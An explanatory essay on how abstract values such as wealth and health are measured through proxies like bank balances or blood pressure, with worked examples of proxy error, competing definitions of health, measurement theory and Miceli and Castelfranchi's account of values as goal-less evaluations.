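# Measuring abstract values such as wealth and health through proxies, and what this does to decisions

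## What are abstract values and proxies?

Wealth includes money, houses, pensions, shares and businesses, minus any debts. Money is easy to count and the rest often is not, so people tend to judge how wealthy someone is by their money. *No Pizza for You*, a 2017 conference paper by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues on software agents that make choices on behalf of people, uses this as an example of a general difficulty. Values are abstract and depend on context, which makes them hard to measure directly, so people measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the value. Health presents the same difficulty. Eating well, exercising and avoiding stress all contribute to it, but none of them is health by itself.

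An *abstract value* is a general respect in which situations can be better or worse, and many different concrete things can promote it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of a value they have not measured, as when money held stands in for wealth or blood pressure for health. A *goal* is a state of affairs that an agent (a person, or a program that acts) wants to bring about, such as having $10,000 in savings by June. An agent can reach a goal like that and then drop it, but there is no point at which a value such as health is completed. The psychologist Kurt Lewin made this point about fairness, which he said guides what people do without being something they try to reach. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) collects ten definitions of "value" from the literature, including Lewin's, which differ on whether a value is a belief, a principle,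 a conviction or something else. Cranefield and colleagues call a value a very abstract goal, while *A cognitive approach to values* (Miceli and Castelfranchi, 1989) treats it as a highly general kind of evaluation.

Cranefield and colleagues give values two properties. The first is genericity, which means that the same value applies in many concrete situations. In their example, a man who is trying to lose weight eats a cake on his birthday. They suggest it would be better if he walked to the shop for it instead of driving, so health bears on how he travels as well as on what he eats. The second is comparison, which means that people can use a value to rank situations in that one respect. For health, salad ranks above pizza, however the two rank for pleasure or cost.

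Together, these properties largely explain why proxies are so common. People who have to compare situations want a scale, but a value like health, which covers diet, transport and stress, does not come with one. A step count provides a scale, but it includes only part of what the value covers, such as walking to the shop, and leaves out diet.

### Two things called measuring a value

"Measuring values" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean measuring how much a person cares about health or how healthy the person is.

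Psychologists' surveys of values measure what people care about. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes four questionnaires that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed for this purpose. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 abstract items, including "wealth", on a scale from -1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). A shorter questionnaire, which the European Social Survey uses, has 21 brief portraits of people and what matters to them. Respondents say how much each person is like them, and researchers infer the respondents' values from the people they resemble, according to documentation of the scale by GESIS, a German social science institute. This measurement is therefore also indirect, and it is fairly noisy. Schwartz gives the ten value scores from the 21 portraits an average reliability of 0.57,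 which means, roughly, that a little over half of the variation in a score reflects something consistent and the rest is error.

None of this measures how much wealth or health anyone has. The importance people attach to something and the amount they have of it can even move in opposite directions. According to Schwartz's *Basic Human Values*, people mostly attach more importance to values they can easily attain, but material well-being and security are exceptions, which people in economic hardship care about more than people in comfort do. A government that saw the importance of wealth rising in its surveys could therefore conclude that its citizens were getting wealthier when they were getting poorer.

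Formal models of values therefore need two separate numbers. In Osman and d'Inverno's model, a value such as fairness has a number for its importance and is linked to concrete properties that a program can check. In one of their examples, a mutual aid group takes fairness to mean that nobody asks for more help than they volunteer. A second group, whose volunteers support older people, cannot use that property because the older people ask for help and usually do not volunteer. It instead checks whether the volunteers share the work evenly. The two groups might care equally about fairness and still need different measures of it.

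The checkable property is still a proxy here, even though Osman and d'Inverno say that it gives fairness its concrete meaning in that community. If fairness meant nothing more than that property, the measure could not get it wrong. But the second group could find the first property unsuitable only because its members already had some idea of fairness to compare it with. The value is therefore distinct from the proxy, even where nobody can state the value in full. The difference is clearer with wealth, since everyone agrees that a house counts as wealth.

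Money held and blood pressure are proxies for how wealthy or healthy someone is, and the rest of the subject concerns this kind of measurement. One result from research on what people care about is also relevant, because designers of artificial agents build on it. Schwartz arranges ten basic values (19 in a finer version) in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Self-enhancement is opposite concern for others, and openness to change is opposite conservation. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations, though Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, sorted 318 studies into eight clusters and found two that clearly did not fit.

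### The value, the proxy and the error

Let V be how far a situation realises the value, and P the reading on the proxy. The error is P − V.

This notation assumes a little more than the comparison property provides. Salad may be healthier than pizza even if there is no answer to how much healthier it is, but treating V as a number assumes there is one. Subtraction also requires P and V to be on the same scale. Money and wealth are both measured in dollars, but blood pressure is measured in millimetres of mercury and health is not, so in that case P has to mean the reading converted to the scale of V. The conversion can introduce its own errors.

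Five invented households illustrate how an abstract value relates to its proxies. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and wealth means the value of everything a household owns, including money, minus its debts.

| Household | Money held (P) | Total wealth (V) | Error (P − V) | Rank by money | Rank by wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 150 | −148 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 10 | −5 | 4 | 5 |
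| C | 8 | 200 | −192 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 15 | 390 | −375 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 250 | −230 | 1 | 2 |

The amounts are realistic for the United States. 24/7 Wall St.'s *American Families’ Net Worth Jumped 37% Since 2019* (2026) gives 2022 medians of $8,000 in transaction accounts (the most accessible savings) and $192,900 in net worth, so household C is near the middle on both. Housing accounts for much of the difference between savings and net worth. The median homeowner had $201,000 in home equity that year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2019 to 2022*. Most families' net worth has since risen moderately, according to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026).

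Money understates wealth in every row, by 190 on average. The error varies from −5 to −375, which is why ranking the households by money wrongly puts A below B and D below E. If the error were −190 for every household, the two rankings would be identical, and anyone who knew the figure could correct for it by adding 190.

Households like Household A are common. *The Wealthy Hand-to-Mouth* (Kaplan, Violante and Weidner, 2014) estimates, from US survey data for 1989 to 2010, that about a third of households hold little or no liquid wealth and spend all their available income in each pay period. Two-thirds of these own sizable assets such as a house or a retirement account, so the bank balance would be a badly misleading measure of wealth for more than one household in five. In the paper's model, this is a sensible choice because the house or pension earns a higher return than cash, and the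 extra return more than makes up for less even spending over time.

The same study illustrates that whether money is a good measure depends on what it is meant to measure. When Kaplan and colleagues used liquid wealth to identify hand-to-mouth households, those households' spending responded significantly more to temporary changes in income than other households' did. When they used net worth instead, they found no significant difference. A family's bank balance is therefore a better guide than its net worth to how it will react to losing a week's pay.

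*Correlation* is the usual summary of how closely a proxy follows a value. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 when they show no straight-line trend. The calculation for the table starts by multiplying each household's distance from the average in money (10) by its distance from the average in wealth (200). Household A is 8 below in money and 50 below in wealth, which gives 400. The five products add up to 2,800. Dividing this by about 4,102, the largest total possible with the same spreads, gives a correlation of 0.68. A constant error does not change the correlation, so a proxy can correlate perfectly with a value and still be far too low every time.

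*Expected value* is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. For a household drawn at random from the five, expected wealth is 200. If we learn that the household holds at least 8 in money, it must be C, D or E, and expected wealth rises to 280. If we learn that it holds less than 8, expected wealth falls to 80. Knowing how much money a household holds therefore helps us estimate its wealth, even though the household with the most money is not the wealthiest.

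### Three uses of a proxy

How much the error matters depends on what people do with the proxy.

People may use a proxy as evidence about an abstract value. For example, a researcher who sees a household's bank balance might raise an estimate of its wealth from 200 to 280. The estimate will often be wrong for a particular household, but the researcher can say how uncertain it is and improve it with other facts, such as whether the household owns its home.

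They may also simply choose the option with the highest or lowest P. Cranefield and colleagues' agent chooses a meal this way, using numbers for its effects on health, wealth and other values. Suppose a charity has one grant and wants to give it to the least wealthy of the five households. If it goes by money, it will pick A, whose wealth is 150, and pass over B, whose wealth is 10. This is better than drawing lots, where the recipient's expected wealth would be 200, but A is still the wrong household. Money puts eight of the ten possible pairs of households in the right order, but A and B are one of the other two pairs. The quality of a choice depends on the proxy's error among the few options in contention, and a correlation over the whole group may be a poor measure of that error.

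Finally, people may use a proxy to decide rewards, which may change P itself. If A hires a financial adviser to make it wealthier and pays the adviser according to the money in its accounts, the adviser can have A borrow 50 against its house. Money held then goes from 2 to 52, the highest of the five, while wealth stays at 150, less any fees. People who use a proxy only to choose can also end up rewarding others for changing it, without intending to. If the charity announces its rule in advance, household E can put 19 of its 20 towards its mortgage and qualify for the grant with its wealth of 250 intact.

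In both cases the household's wealth stayed the same, and only the relation between money and wealth changed. The correlation between the two was 0.68 in the original table, and it fell to 0.03 after A's loan, with the other four households unchanged.

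## Why can a value such as health not be observed directly?

The table of five households listed each household's total wealth, which made it easy to see how far off the money column was. In practice, somebody has to work out total wealth, which takes effort and a few contestable decisions. Nobody has produced a measure of health that everyone accepts, and there are several reasons for that.

### What gets in the way

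People can be unhealthy in many ways. *What makes a health system good?*, an article on cost-effectiveness in health care, lists influenza, depression, spina bifida, herpes and rheumatoid arthritis, which affect people very differently. The article argues that treating them all as reducing one common thing is a substantive assumption. Illnesses have no prices to put them on one scale, unlike most forms of wealth, such as houses and share portfolios.

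The harm an illness does also depends on a person's circumstances. The philosopher John Broome points out that asthma is less bad for people in good housing and blindness is less bad for people with internet access. He concludes that no type of illness has a fixed effect on well-being, and that researchers should measure the harm of disease by its effect on well-being in the circumstances. Hausman (2012), in *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease*, replies that people in the same physical and mental state are equally healthy wherever they live, even if the state matters more to some of them. Someone who adapts to paraplegia can have an excellent life and still be unable to walk. Similarly, someone measuring wealth has to decide whether a person with $200,000 is wealthier in a cheap town, where the money buys more, than in an expensive one.

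Health also depends partly on what a body could do. A person whose blood does not clot may look and feel like anyone else until they cut themselves. Similarly, a house is worth what a buyer would pay if the owner sold it, and the value of a pension depends on how long its owner will live. It is not obvious which of these possible futures should count towards the value. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, distinguishes being unhealthy from being likely to become so. An appendix can become inflamed, but having one is not a disease. Lucrezia Borgia supposedly built up a tolerance for arsenic so that she could share poisoned dinners with her enemies. According to Boorse's account, the tolerance did not itself make her healthier, though it made her "the healthiest person at the end of the meal". A measure designed to predict survival would have to include her tolerance.

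Even someone who knew everything about two people's bodies might be unable to say which of them was healthier, because the answer can depend on how much weight each aspect of health gets. Suppose Ann scores 9 out of 10 for mobility and 4 for hearing, while Bob scores 5 and 9. If mobility has a weight of *w* and hearing has a weight of 1 − *w*, Ann's total is 4 + 5*w* and Bob's is 9 − 4*w*. Ann is healthier if *w* is above 5/9, and Bob is healthier if it is below. Cal, who scores 4 and 3, is less healthy than either of them at any weights because he scores lower on both measures.

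Hausman therefore calls the relation "healthier than" incomplete, meaning that it ranks only some pairs of health states. Similarly, one shopping basket is clearly bigger than another only if it contains at least as much of everything. People can still judge how good or bad each state is, and health economists use these judgements as their measure. For example, the weights in quality-adjusted life years, a common unit in health economics, express how much people value a condition rather than how much health it contains.

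Finally, people who share a value may disagree about what it consists of. *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, by van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, describes two house buyers who both want fun and comfort. One thinks fun means living in the centre, and the other thinks it means living near nature. For comfort, both want quiet and space, but the second buyer has a car and also wants parking. The paper's method breaks each abstract aim into more concrete ones until it reaches something like floor area. This shows where the buyers differ but does not make them agree. People can disagree about wealth in the same way, for example over whether a state pension counts. Miceli and Castelfranchi regard some of this indefiniteness as part of what a value is.

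### Hidden and undetermined quantities

These obstacles create two problems. Sometimes a definite quantity exists but has not been observed. A man with early diabetes secretes too little insulin whether or not he notices symptoms, and a secret bank account contains a particular sum. Better instruments or more honest answers bring the estimate closer to the truth. In other cases, there is no single quantity to measure until someone decides what to count. Even a perfect scan of Ann and Bob would not reveal who is healthier, because no scan can supply *w*.

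The proxy's error, P − V, has a definite size when V is hidden, even if nobody knows it, but is undefined when V is undetermined, because V does not have a value yet.

The household table also had this second problem. Household B had a total wealth of 10 (in thousands of dollars), the least of the five. Suppose B is a retired teacher with a state pension that would cost 300 to buy from an insurer but that B cannot sell, and no other household has such a pension. If the pension counts as wealth, B has 310, second only to D, and A becomes the least wealthy household with 150. The charity gave its grant to A because A held the least money, so it chose the least wealthy household only if the pension counts. More information about the households would not settle whether it should.

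In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden make a related distinction between two kinds of statistical model. In a *reflective* model, the unobserved quantity causes the measurements, as when a person's dominance leads them to agree with questionnaire items about wanting power over others. In a *formative* model, the measurements make up the quantity. Researchers construct socioeconomic status, for example, from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise improves someone's socioeconomic status and is not caused by that improvement.

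A formative total can be definite once people agree on its parts and weights, as net worth usually is. But using statistics to choose the weights does not show that the total exists independently of its parts. Borsboom (2006) makes this point about principal component analysis, a technique that condenses many variables into a few scores. The scores depend on the variables in much the same way as a sum depends on the numbers in it. Researchers also use this technique to build wealth indices from lists of possessions.

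Most real measures involve both problems. Someone decides that a house counts as wealth, and then someone has to estimate what it is worth.

### Three definitions of health

Boorse defines health as normal functional ability. A normal function is what a part of the body typically contributes to survival and reproduction in a *reference class*, meaning an age group of one sex of a species. People are healthy if each internal part is ready to perform its normal functions, on typical occasions, with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces one of these abilities below typical efficiency. In Boorse's view, this definition is purely biological and involves no value judgement.

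The World Health Organization's 1948 definition requires more than the absence of disease. It describes health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being". In *How should we define health?* (2011), Huber, Knottnerus and colleagues object that hardly anyone would be healthy for long by this standard. They think it encourages companies and clinics to treat ever milder conditions, and that it counts everyone with a chronic disease as ill, however well they live with it. Health defined this way also cannot be measured, since nobody can say when well-being is complete. After a Dutch conference of 38 experts, they proposed defining health instead as "the ability to adapt and to self manage".

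An invented patient shows how much the three differ. At 50 she has no disease, does her job and looks after herself, but she has been lonely since her divorce. By 60 she has many friends and has developed diabetes, which she manages so well that it rarely interferes with her life.

| Patient | Normal functioning | Complete well-being | Ability to adapt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At 50: lonely, no disease, copes well | Healthy | Not healthy | Healthy |
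| At 60: content, well-managed diabetes | Not healthy | Not healthy | Healthy |

Whether she lost her health during those ten years depends on the definition. If health is normal functioning, she did lose it. If it is the ability to adapt, she was healthy throughout, and if it is complete well-being, she was not healthy at either age. The definition also determines what to measure. A test of insulin secretion is directly relevant to normal functioning, while the ability to adapt would need a measure of how she copes. Huber and colleagues acknowledged that few such measures existed, and Huber, van Vliet and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a ‘patient-centred’ operationalisation of the new dynamic concept of health*, later asked stakeholders what they saw as indicators of health.

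Boorse has good arguments against definitions of health that rely on well-being or adaptation. Being short can reduce someone's quality of life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. As for adaptation, the physician J. A. Ryle suggested that a small, stocky miner from Durham, whose physique partly reflected childhood malnutrition, was probably better adapted to work underground than a robust police recruit. Boorse replies that a condition can help someone at work and still be a disease; if it couldn't, miners would find it harder to claim compensation.

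If Boorse were right, the facts would determine a person's health even though we could not observe it directly. However, he accepts that the line between normal and abnormal efficiency is partly conventional. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that nothing in nature determines the right reference class either. People with a particular disease also form a naturally occurring group, and if we compared diabetics only with one another, low insulin secretion would be typical. Even a complete list of Ann's and Bob's dysfunctions would not determine which of them is healthier. Hundertmark (2026) considers purely biological definitions like Boorse's implausibly extreme, and ties health to ability partly to avoid them.

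### What does a health score measure?

The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the procedures for measuring it. His experiments created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and every existing gauge broke down, so he had to keep devising new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that he considered length measured by ruler and length measured by light signals to be strictly two concepts, though he allowed people to use one name where the results agreed. Bridgman may not have intended a general theory of meaning, but his idea became one, known as *operationalism*. Applied to health, it implies that a blood test and a questionnaire measure two different things.

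The trouble with operationalism is that it implies a measure can't be wrong. If health is whatever a certain questionnaire measures, the questionnaire is right by definition. Nobody could make it more accurate, because any revision, even dropping one question, would create a new concept.

Borsboom and colleagues defend the opposite view for psychological tests. They argue that anyone who uses a statistical model with a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity used to explain patterns in people's answers, has to treat that quantity as real. If a test ranks John above Jane for intelligence, psychologists accept that the ranking could be mistaken, but it can only be mistaken if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. The psychologist Samuel Messick similarly wrote that people who think they can be wrong about something have to be realists about it.

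This argument shows what users of the models must assume, but not that the assumption is true. A model can fit well even when no underlying quantity produces the answers. In one demonstration that the paper cites, a researcher treated people's coin tosses as test answers, and the results fitted a standard measurement model perfectly. A model with five continuous personality traits can also fit the same correlations as a model with six types of people. A good fit would therefore be weak evidence that influenza and arthritis reduce one underlying quantity called health.

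Realists also disagree about what a latent variable causes. Borsboom and colleagues held that differences in the variable could explain differences between people even if it did not affect any individual's answers. Weinberger objected that a cause has to work within individuals. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the models' assumptions are. The objection matters in practice because a score that distinguishes well between patients may not be good at following one patient's recovery.

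The philosophers Hasok Chang and Eran Tal point out that we cannot tell which thermometer is accurate without knowing the temperature, and cannot know the temperature without an accurate thermometer. Tal's *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Chang's solution, which is that people use the concept and the instrument to improve each other in rounds. People began by ordering things roughly from hot to cold. Readings from simple instruments matched most of that ordering and corrected some of it, which made the concept more precise and better instruments possible. Tal and others add that a reading means nothing without a model of how the instrument interacts with the object. They trust a result when it is consistent with background theory and with the results from other instruments.

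But instruments that share a bias can agree on the wrong answer. With health, each round could also move the concept towards whatever is easiest to measure, and the growing agreement would look like progress.

Realism seems right about insulin secretion, which existed before anyone could test for it. It is much less plausible for an overall health score. Bridgman was closer to the truth about such scores, because choosing the weights partly decides what the score means. The score can still be wrong, for instance if it leaves out something its designers meant to count.

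### Is temperature any different?

Thermometers also measure temperature indirectly, for example through the height of a column of mercury, and this causes hardly any trouble today. So indirectness alone doesn't explain why health is hard to measure.

Temperature was once difficult to measure. In 1896 the physicist Ernst Mach noted that thermometer fluids expand at different rates when heated, and that the ratio between these rates is not constant. Two thermometers with different fluids can therefore agree at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagree in between. Mach thought that there was no fact about which fluid expanded uniformly, and that people had to choose one.

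Physicists have since developed a theory of the thermometer that explains why its reading changes with temperature and how to correct for interference. They also have independent ways of measuring temperature that agree. Using only a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated would be circular, because the thermometer itself relies on expansion. But physicists can check it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which relies on changes in pressure instead.

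Another advantage of temperature is that a physical test can show whether two very different things are equally hot. If a spoon and a cup of tea are at the same temperature, no net heat flows between them when they touch. No comparable test shows that a case of depression is as bad as a case of arthritis. Temperature still requires some decisions, though. "The temperature of this room" is slightly vague, because the air is warmer near the ceiling. Specialists in measurement call this vagueness *definitional uncertainty* and include it in their estimates of how far off a result might be.

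Wealth shares many of these advantages. Accounting explains how the parts make up the total, and researchers can compare survey answers with bank records, or a valuation with a later sale price. These checks work less well for a family business that nobody has tried to sell. Individual components of health can have these advantages too. Physics explains how a blood pressure cuff works, and doctors can compare its readings with those from a sensor inside an artery.

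There is much less theory to explain measurements of overall health than measurements of temperature. Statistical models relate questionnaire answers to a score, but they do not explain how someone's health leads them to tick a particular box. Different methods can also disagree. When someone adapts to paraplegia, a well-being questionnaire may show a recovery while a walking test shows none. Physicists with two conflicting thermometers would look for the faulty one, but these two results may both be right because the tests measure different aspects of health.

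A single number may not always be the right goal when measuring an abstract value. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argue that poverty has too many sides for a single scale to capture without losing meaning. They recommend either a set of indicators or different measures for different purposes.

### Who should decide what counts?

If a measure depends on a value judgement, it matters who makes the judgement. Alexandrova and Fabian discuss this in *Democratising Measurement* for *thick concepts*, which both describe and evaluate. Well-being is their main example. People use facts to decide whether someone is doing well, and they draw conclusions about what ought to be done. But they need some view of what is good for a person to tell which facts are relevant.

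Researchers could try to avoid the issue by making "well-being" a technical term for, say, the answer to a question about life satisfaction. They could also defend a value judgement of their own, or settle the matter with the people the research will affect. Alexandrova and Fabian think any of these can be appropriate, but favour the joint approach when research is close to policy. Researchers who give a word a technical meaning are still responsible for foreseeable misuse of their results. Those who rely on their own values may also contribute to coercion. For example, economists in the UK found that mental illness was the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended more cognitive behavioural therapy, which can become a condition for receiving unemployment benefits.

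Alexandrova and Fabian tried the joint approach with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity that wanted to know whether it was helping its clients to thrive. A survey about what thriving means received 1,550 responses from the charity's users. A working group of people with experience of financial insecurity, charity staff and academics then conducted 23 interviews and drafted a theory. They revised it at a workshop with 12 more people who had experienced hardship, and put it to the charity's users in a second survey. The group agreed on a concept of thriving but did not yet have a fully validated scale when Alexandrova and Fabian wrote about the project. The project is therefore good evidence that people can define such a concept together, but weaker evidence that they can measure it.

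One obvious objection to this approach is that if every charity and town develops its own measure, nobody can tell whether people are better off in one place than in another. A health ministry that has to divide its budget between diseases needs a common scale. Alexandrova and Fabian concede that their approach may not suit national or international statistics, and that involving non-specialists at every stage may compromise technical quality. They answer that leaving the technical work to specialists has a drawback too. If an item has the wrong statistical properties, the developers of a questionnaire may drop it, even when it covers an ability that patients consider crucial to their quality of life.

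The loss of comparability is a serious objection to using local measures for international disease statistics, but it matters much less to the charity Turn2us, which wanted to track its own effects. Turn2us had found the standard questionnaires unsuitable because some were too long for people urgently seeking money, and the questions about subjective well-being barely reflected the help it gave.

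### Testing whether a measure is valid

The *validity* of a measure is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that it measures what it is named after. Validity is different from reliability, which is the consistency of a measure's results. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable, but every reading is wrong.

Researchers check whether a measure covers what they meant to count. For example, the amount of money a person holds is a poor measure of wealth because it leaves out houses. Researchers also check whether the measure agrees with others. Two depression questionnaires should rank patients similarly, and should agree with each other more than either does with a vocabulary test. Researchers have further evidence if the measure predicts outcomes, for instance if people with poor health scores are more likely to end up in hospital.

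There is no perfect measure of health to check the others against. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed *construct validity* for such cases in 1955. Researchers state how the unobserved quantity should relate to other things, then see whether the scores show those relationships. This works only if they have a theory worth testing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexandrova accepts the method in principle but finds that researchers who measure happiness often avoid theorising about it and rely on their respondents' everyday beliefs.

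Messick later argued that researchers validate an interpretation of a score, not the test itself. For example, the findings of Kaplan and colleagues support reading a low bank balance as a sign that a household will react strongly to a temporary change in income, but not as a measure of its wealth.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a stricter definition: a test is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results, so a correlation is not enough. This definition works well for a test of insulin secretion but poorly for a formative total, because a sum does not cause the numbers that went into it.

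The usual tests, which check a score's agreement with other measures or its predictions, also give little help with choosing weights. If mobility and hearing have equal weight, Ann scores 6.5 and Bob scores 7. If mobility has a weight of 0.6 and hearing 0.4, Ann scores 7 and Bob scores 6.6. If the two abilities vary independently and equally widely across a population, the two ways of scoring have a correlation of 0.98. Researchers would struggle to tell them apart with these tests, even though they rank Ann and Bob in opposite orders.

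## What did Miceli and Castelfranchi argue about values?

Miceli and Castelfranchi, two Italian cognitive scientists, define a value as a judgment that something is good that doesn't specify what it is good for. For example, people who say that health matters rarely say what it matters for. If Ann walks better than Bob but hears worse, which of them is healthier depends on how much weight mobility gets compared with hearing. One way to choose the weights is to ask what the health is for. Ann's health is more useful for delivering letters on foot, and Bob's is more useful for tuning pianos.

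### Evaluations and values

Miceli and Castelfranchi's theory starts from beliefs and goals. In the dictionary entry *Evaluation*, which draws on their work, Consoli (2018) explains that both represent the world, but people adjust their beliefs to fit the world and act on the world to make it fit their goals. An evaluation, which connects the two, is a belief about "what is good for what" and why.

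In the abstract of their 1989 paper, Miceli and Castelfranchi define an evaluation of x as an assumption that x has the power to achieve a certain goal. For a person A and a goal g, this can be written as:

**Evaluation:** A believes that x is good for g.

For example, A may believe that a certain knife is good for cutting bread. The belief is wrong if the knife is blunt. A value has the same form, but the goal is missing:

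**Value:** A believes that x is good for ___.

They call this a "cut off" evaluation. Their example is altruism. People who call altruism a value mean that it is good, but they do not specify what it is good for, and they may not know. The same definitions apply to health and wealth:

| | Health | Wealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation | Being healthy is good for working until 70 | Being wealthy is good for retiring at 50 |
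| Another evaluation | Being healthy is good for carrying grandchildren | Being wealthy is good for getting through a year without a job |
| Value | Being healthy is good | Being wealthy is good |

People probably use the blank to mean more than one goal but not every goal, such as "many of the goals that matter", without having a list in mind. If it meant "every goal", the belief that wealth is good would be false, since wealth does not help anyone keep a vow of poverty. If it meant "at least one goal", nearly everything would be good, including arsenic, which is useful for poisoning. The definition requires only that the goal is left unspecified.

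Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, notes that most psychologists now distinguish "value" in the singular from "values" in the plural. The cut-off definition suggests how the two could be related. A thing has value for someone if it serves their goals, and their values are the judgements about what has value that no longer mention a goal.

### What follows from the missing goal

Miceli and Castelfranchi use the definition to explain why values seem unfalsifiable, indefinite and normative. They list these features in their abstract without deriving each one, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct.

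Suppose someone believes that wealth is good for making friends, and then finds that rich people have no more friends than anyone else. This is evidence against that belief, but not against the broader belief that wealth is good, because wealth might be good for something else. No result can refute the broader belief, because however many goals wealth turns out not to help with, someone can always suggest another.

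Values are indefinite because the goal determines how much of something a person needs, and of what kind. Someone who wants a deposit for a house needs a certain amount of cash and cannot use a pension, but someone who wants an income in old age can. Whether to count the state pension of the retired teacher in Household B, which cannot be sold, seemed to have no answer because nobody had said what the wealth was for. The pension should count if the charity is looking for people who will struggle to buy food next year, but not if it is looking for people who have nothing to leave to their children.

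Miceli and Castelfranchi also explain why values feel binding. "Running is good for finishing a marathon" gives a reason to run only to people who want to finish one. "Health is good" leaves out the goal, so nobody can escape it by saying that they have a different one, and it sounds like a rule for everybody. This does not show that values are binding, because leaving the goal out of a piece of advice does not make the advice apply to more people.

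In *The role of evaluation in cognition and social interaction*, Miceli and Castelfranchi (2000) add a fourth feature: values are terminal goals, which people want for their own sake. If we ask someone why they save, they may say that they want a pension, and that they want it in order to be secure. Eventually they stop giving reasons and say that security is just good. The cut-off definition can explain why they stop there, since a value contains no information about any further goal, but it also implies that the chain of reasons may once have continued.

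One objection to the cut-off account is that some things may be good in themselves, in which case "good for what?" has no answer and nothing has gone missing. On this view too, no failed goal could refute a value and reasons would end with it, so those features do not favour either account. A better test is whether people would still want the thing if it served none of their other goals. Hardly anyone would want wealth they could never spend, lend, live in or give away, so the cut-off account is convincing for wealth. It is less convincing for health, which many people would want even if it were useful for nothing else. It seems weakest for altruism, the example in the abstract, because a person may help others simply for their sake.

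### What values do

Miceli and Castelfranchi call a value a borderline mental object because it is a belief that behaves rather like a goal. They think this status lets values serve two functions.

The social function of values comes from their close relation to goals, especially absolute imperatives such as norms. Parents can teach a child that health is good without knowing what the child will later want to do with it. People can also agree on a value when their goals differ. An employer who wants fewer sick days and a patient who wants less pain can both support a new clinic in the name of health. They may discover that their goals differ only when the clinic has to choose how to measure its success.

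The cognitive function comes from the generality of values and their power to generate new evaluations. For example:

1. Health is good.
2. Walking is good for health.
3. So walking is good.

The second step is an ordinary evaluation, with health as the goal. A value can therefore supply a goal for judging other things even though it has no goal of its own. Those things can include ones that nobody had in mind when they learned the value, such as a standing desk. This also explains the genericity that Cranefield and colleagues attribute to values.

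The conclusion in the third step again leaves out the goal. Someone who remembers only that walking is good may keep walking on a broken foot. The second step also requires people to tell whether walking improves health, and they usually need a proxy for that.

### What happens when a proxy restores the goal

The definition lets us infer that choosing a proxy often fills in the missing goal, though Miceli and Castelfranchi don't say this in their abstracts. Researchers who measure health by whether patients survive for five years have replaced "health is good" with something like "health is good for surviving five years".

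This lets researchers test whether a treatment works. They can also stop arguing about how to weigh mobility against hearing and find out how well each predicts survival. V is now hidden rather than undetermined, so researchers can try to estimate the proxy's error.

The disadvantage is that success now counts only for the chosen goal. Suppose that doctors give each of two treatments to 100 similar patients, with these results after five years:

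| | Alive | Alive and able to walk unaided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 |
| Treatment 2 | 76 | 70 |

Treatment 1 is better for surviving five years, and Treatment 2 is better for being able to walk in five years. Neither result shows which treatment is better for health. The doctors could include both goals, but they would then have to decide how much walking matters compared with survival, which is the problem of weights again.

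A hospital that uses Treatment 1 may still announce that it has improved its patients' health. If it said only that more of them survived, a patient who cared more about walking could reply that survival was not the main goal. It is harder to object to better health, partly because the word "health" doesn't specify a goal. But the hospital has evidence about only one goal, so its claim is more persuasive than its evidence justifies. The hospital could avoid this by naming the goal whenever it reports the result.

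The same thing happens with wealth. Among the five households, only D and E hold enough money to pay an unexpected bill of 10 tomorrow. Household C could not pay it, because it holds only 8 of its total wealth of 200 as money. Money held is an excellent measure for this goal but a poor one for the goal of leaving something to one's children, since A holds less money than B but has 140 more in total wealth. So asking how good a proxy money is for wealth is not very informative without saying what the wealth is for.

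Some measures are meant to leave the goal open. Net worth counts a house at roughly its sale price, which the owner could spend on almost anything. This captures more of the breadth of wealth than a bank balance does, but it still favours goals that the owner can achieve with money and that can wait for a sale.

An experiment by Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, suggests that it could be hard to find out which goal people had left out by asking them. Maio and Olson proposed that values are cultural truisms, beliefs that people widely share and rarely question. If so, people should have few reasons ready to support them. They predicted that analysing the reasons for particular values would change those values, and it did. This fits the suggestion that people may not know what their values are good for. It is only indirect evidence, because people who lack a ready argument for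 health may still have goals that health serves. The result also suggests that asking people what health is for may change how much they value it, so their answer may be partly a new decision.

### Did the 1989 paper discuss proxies?

Cranefield and colleagues write that Miceli and Castelfranchi discuss "in depth the consequences of this indirect use of values". This sentence comes right after their example of approximating wealth by money, so a reader would naturally conclude that the 1989 paper is about measuring values through proxies.

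The abstract does not support that conclusion. It covers how values relate to goals, evaluations, norms and standards, and what functions values have, but does not mention measurement or approximation. The word "standard" comes closest, but a value can be a standard for judging other things even if there is no standard for measuring the value itself. The abstract of the 2000 chapter lists emotion, problem solving, decision making and social behaviour, but not measurement.

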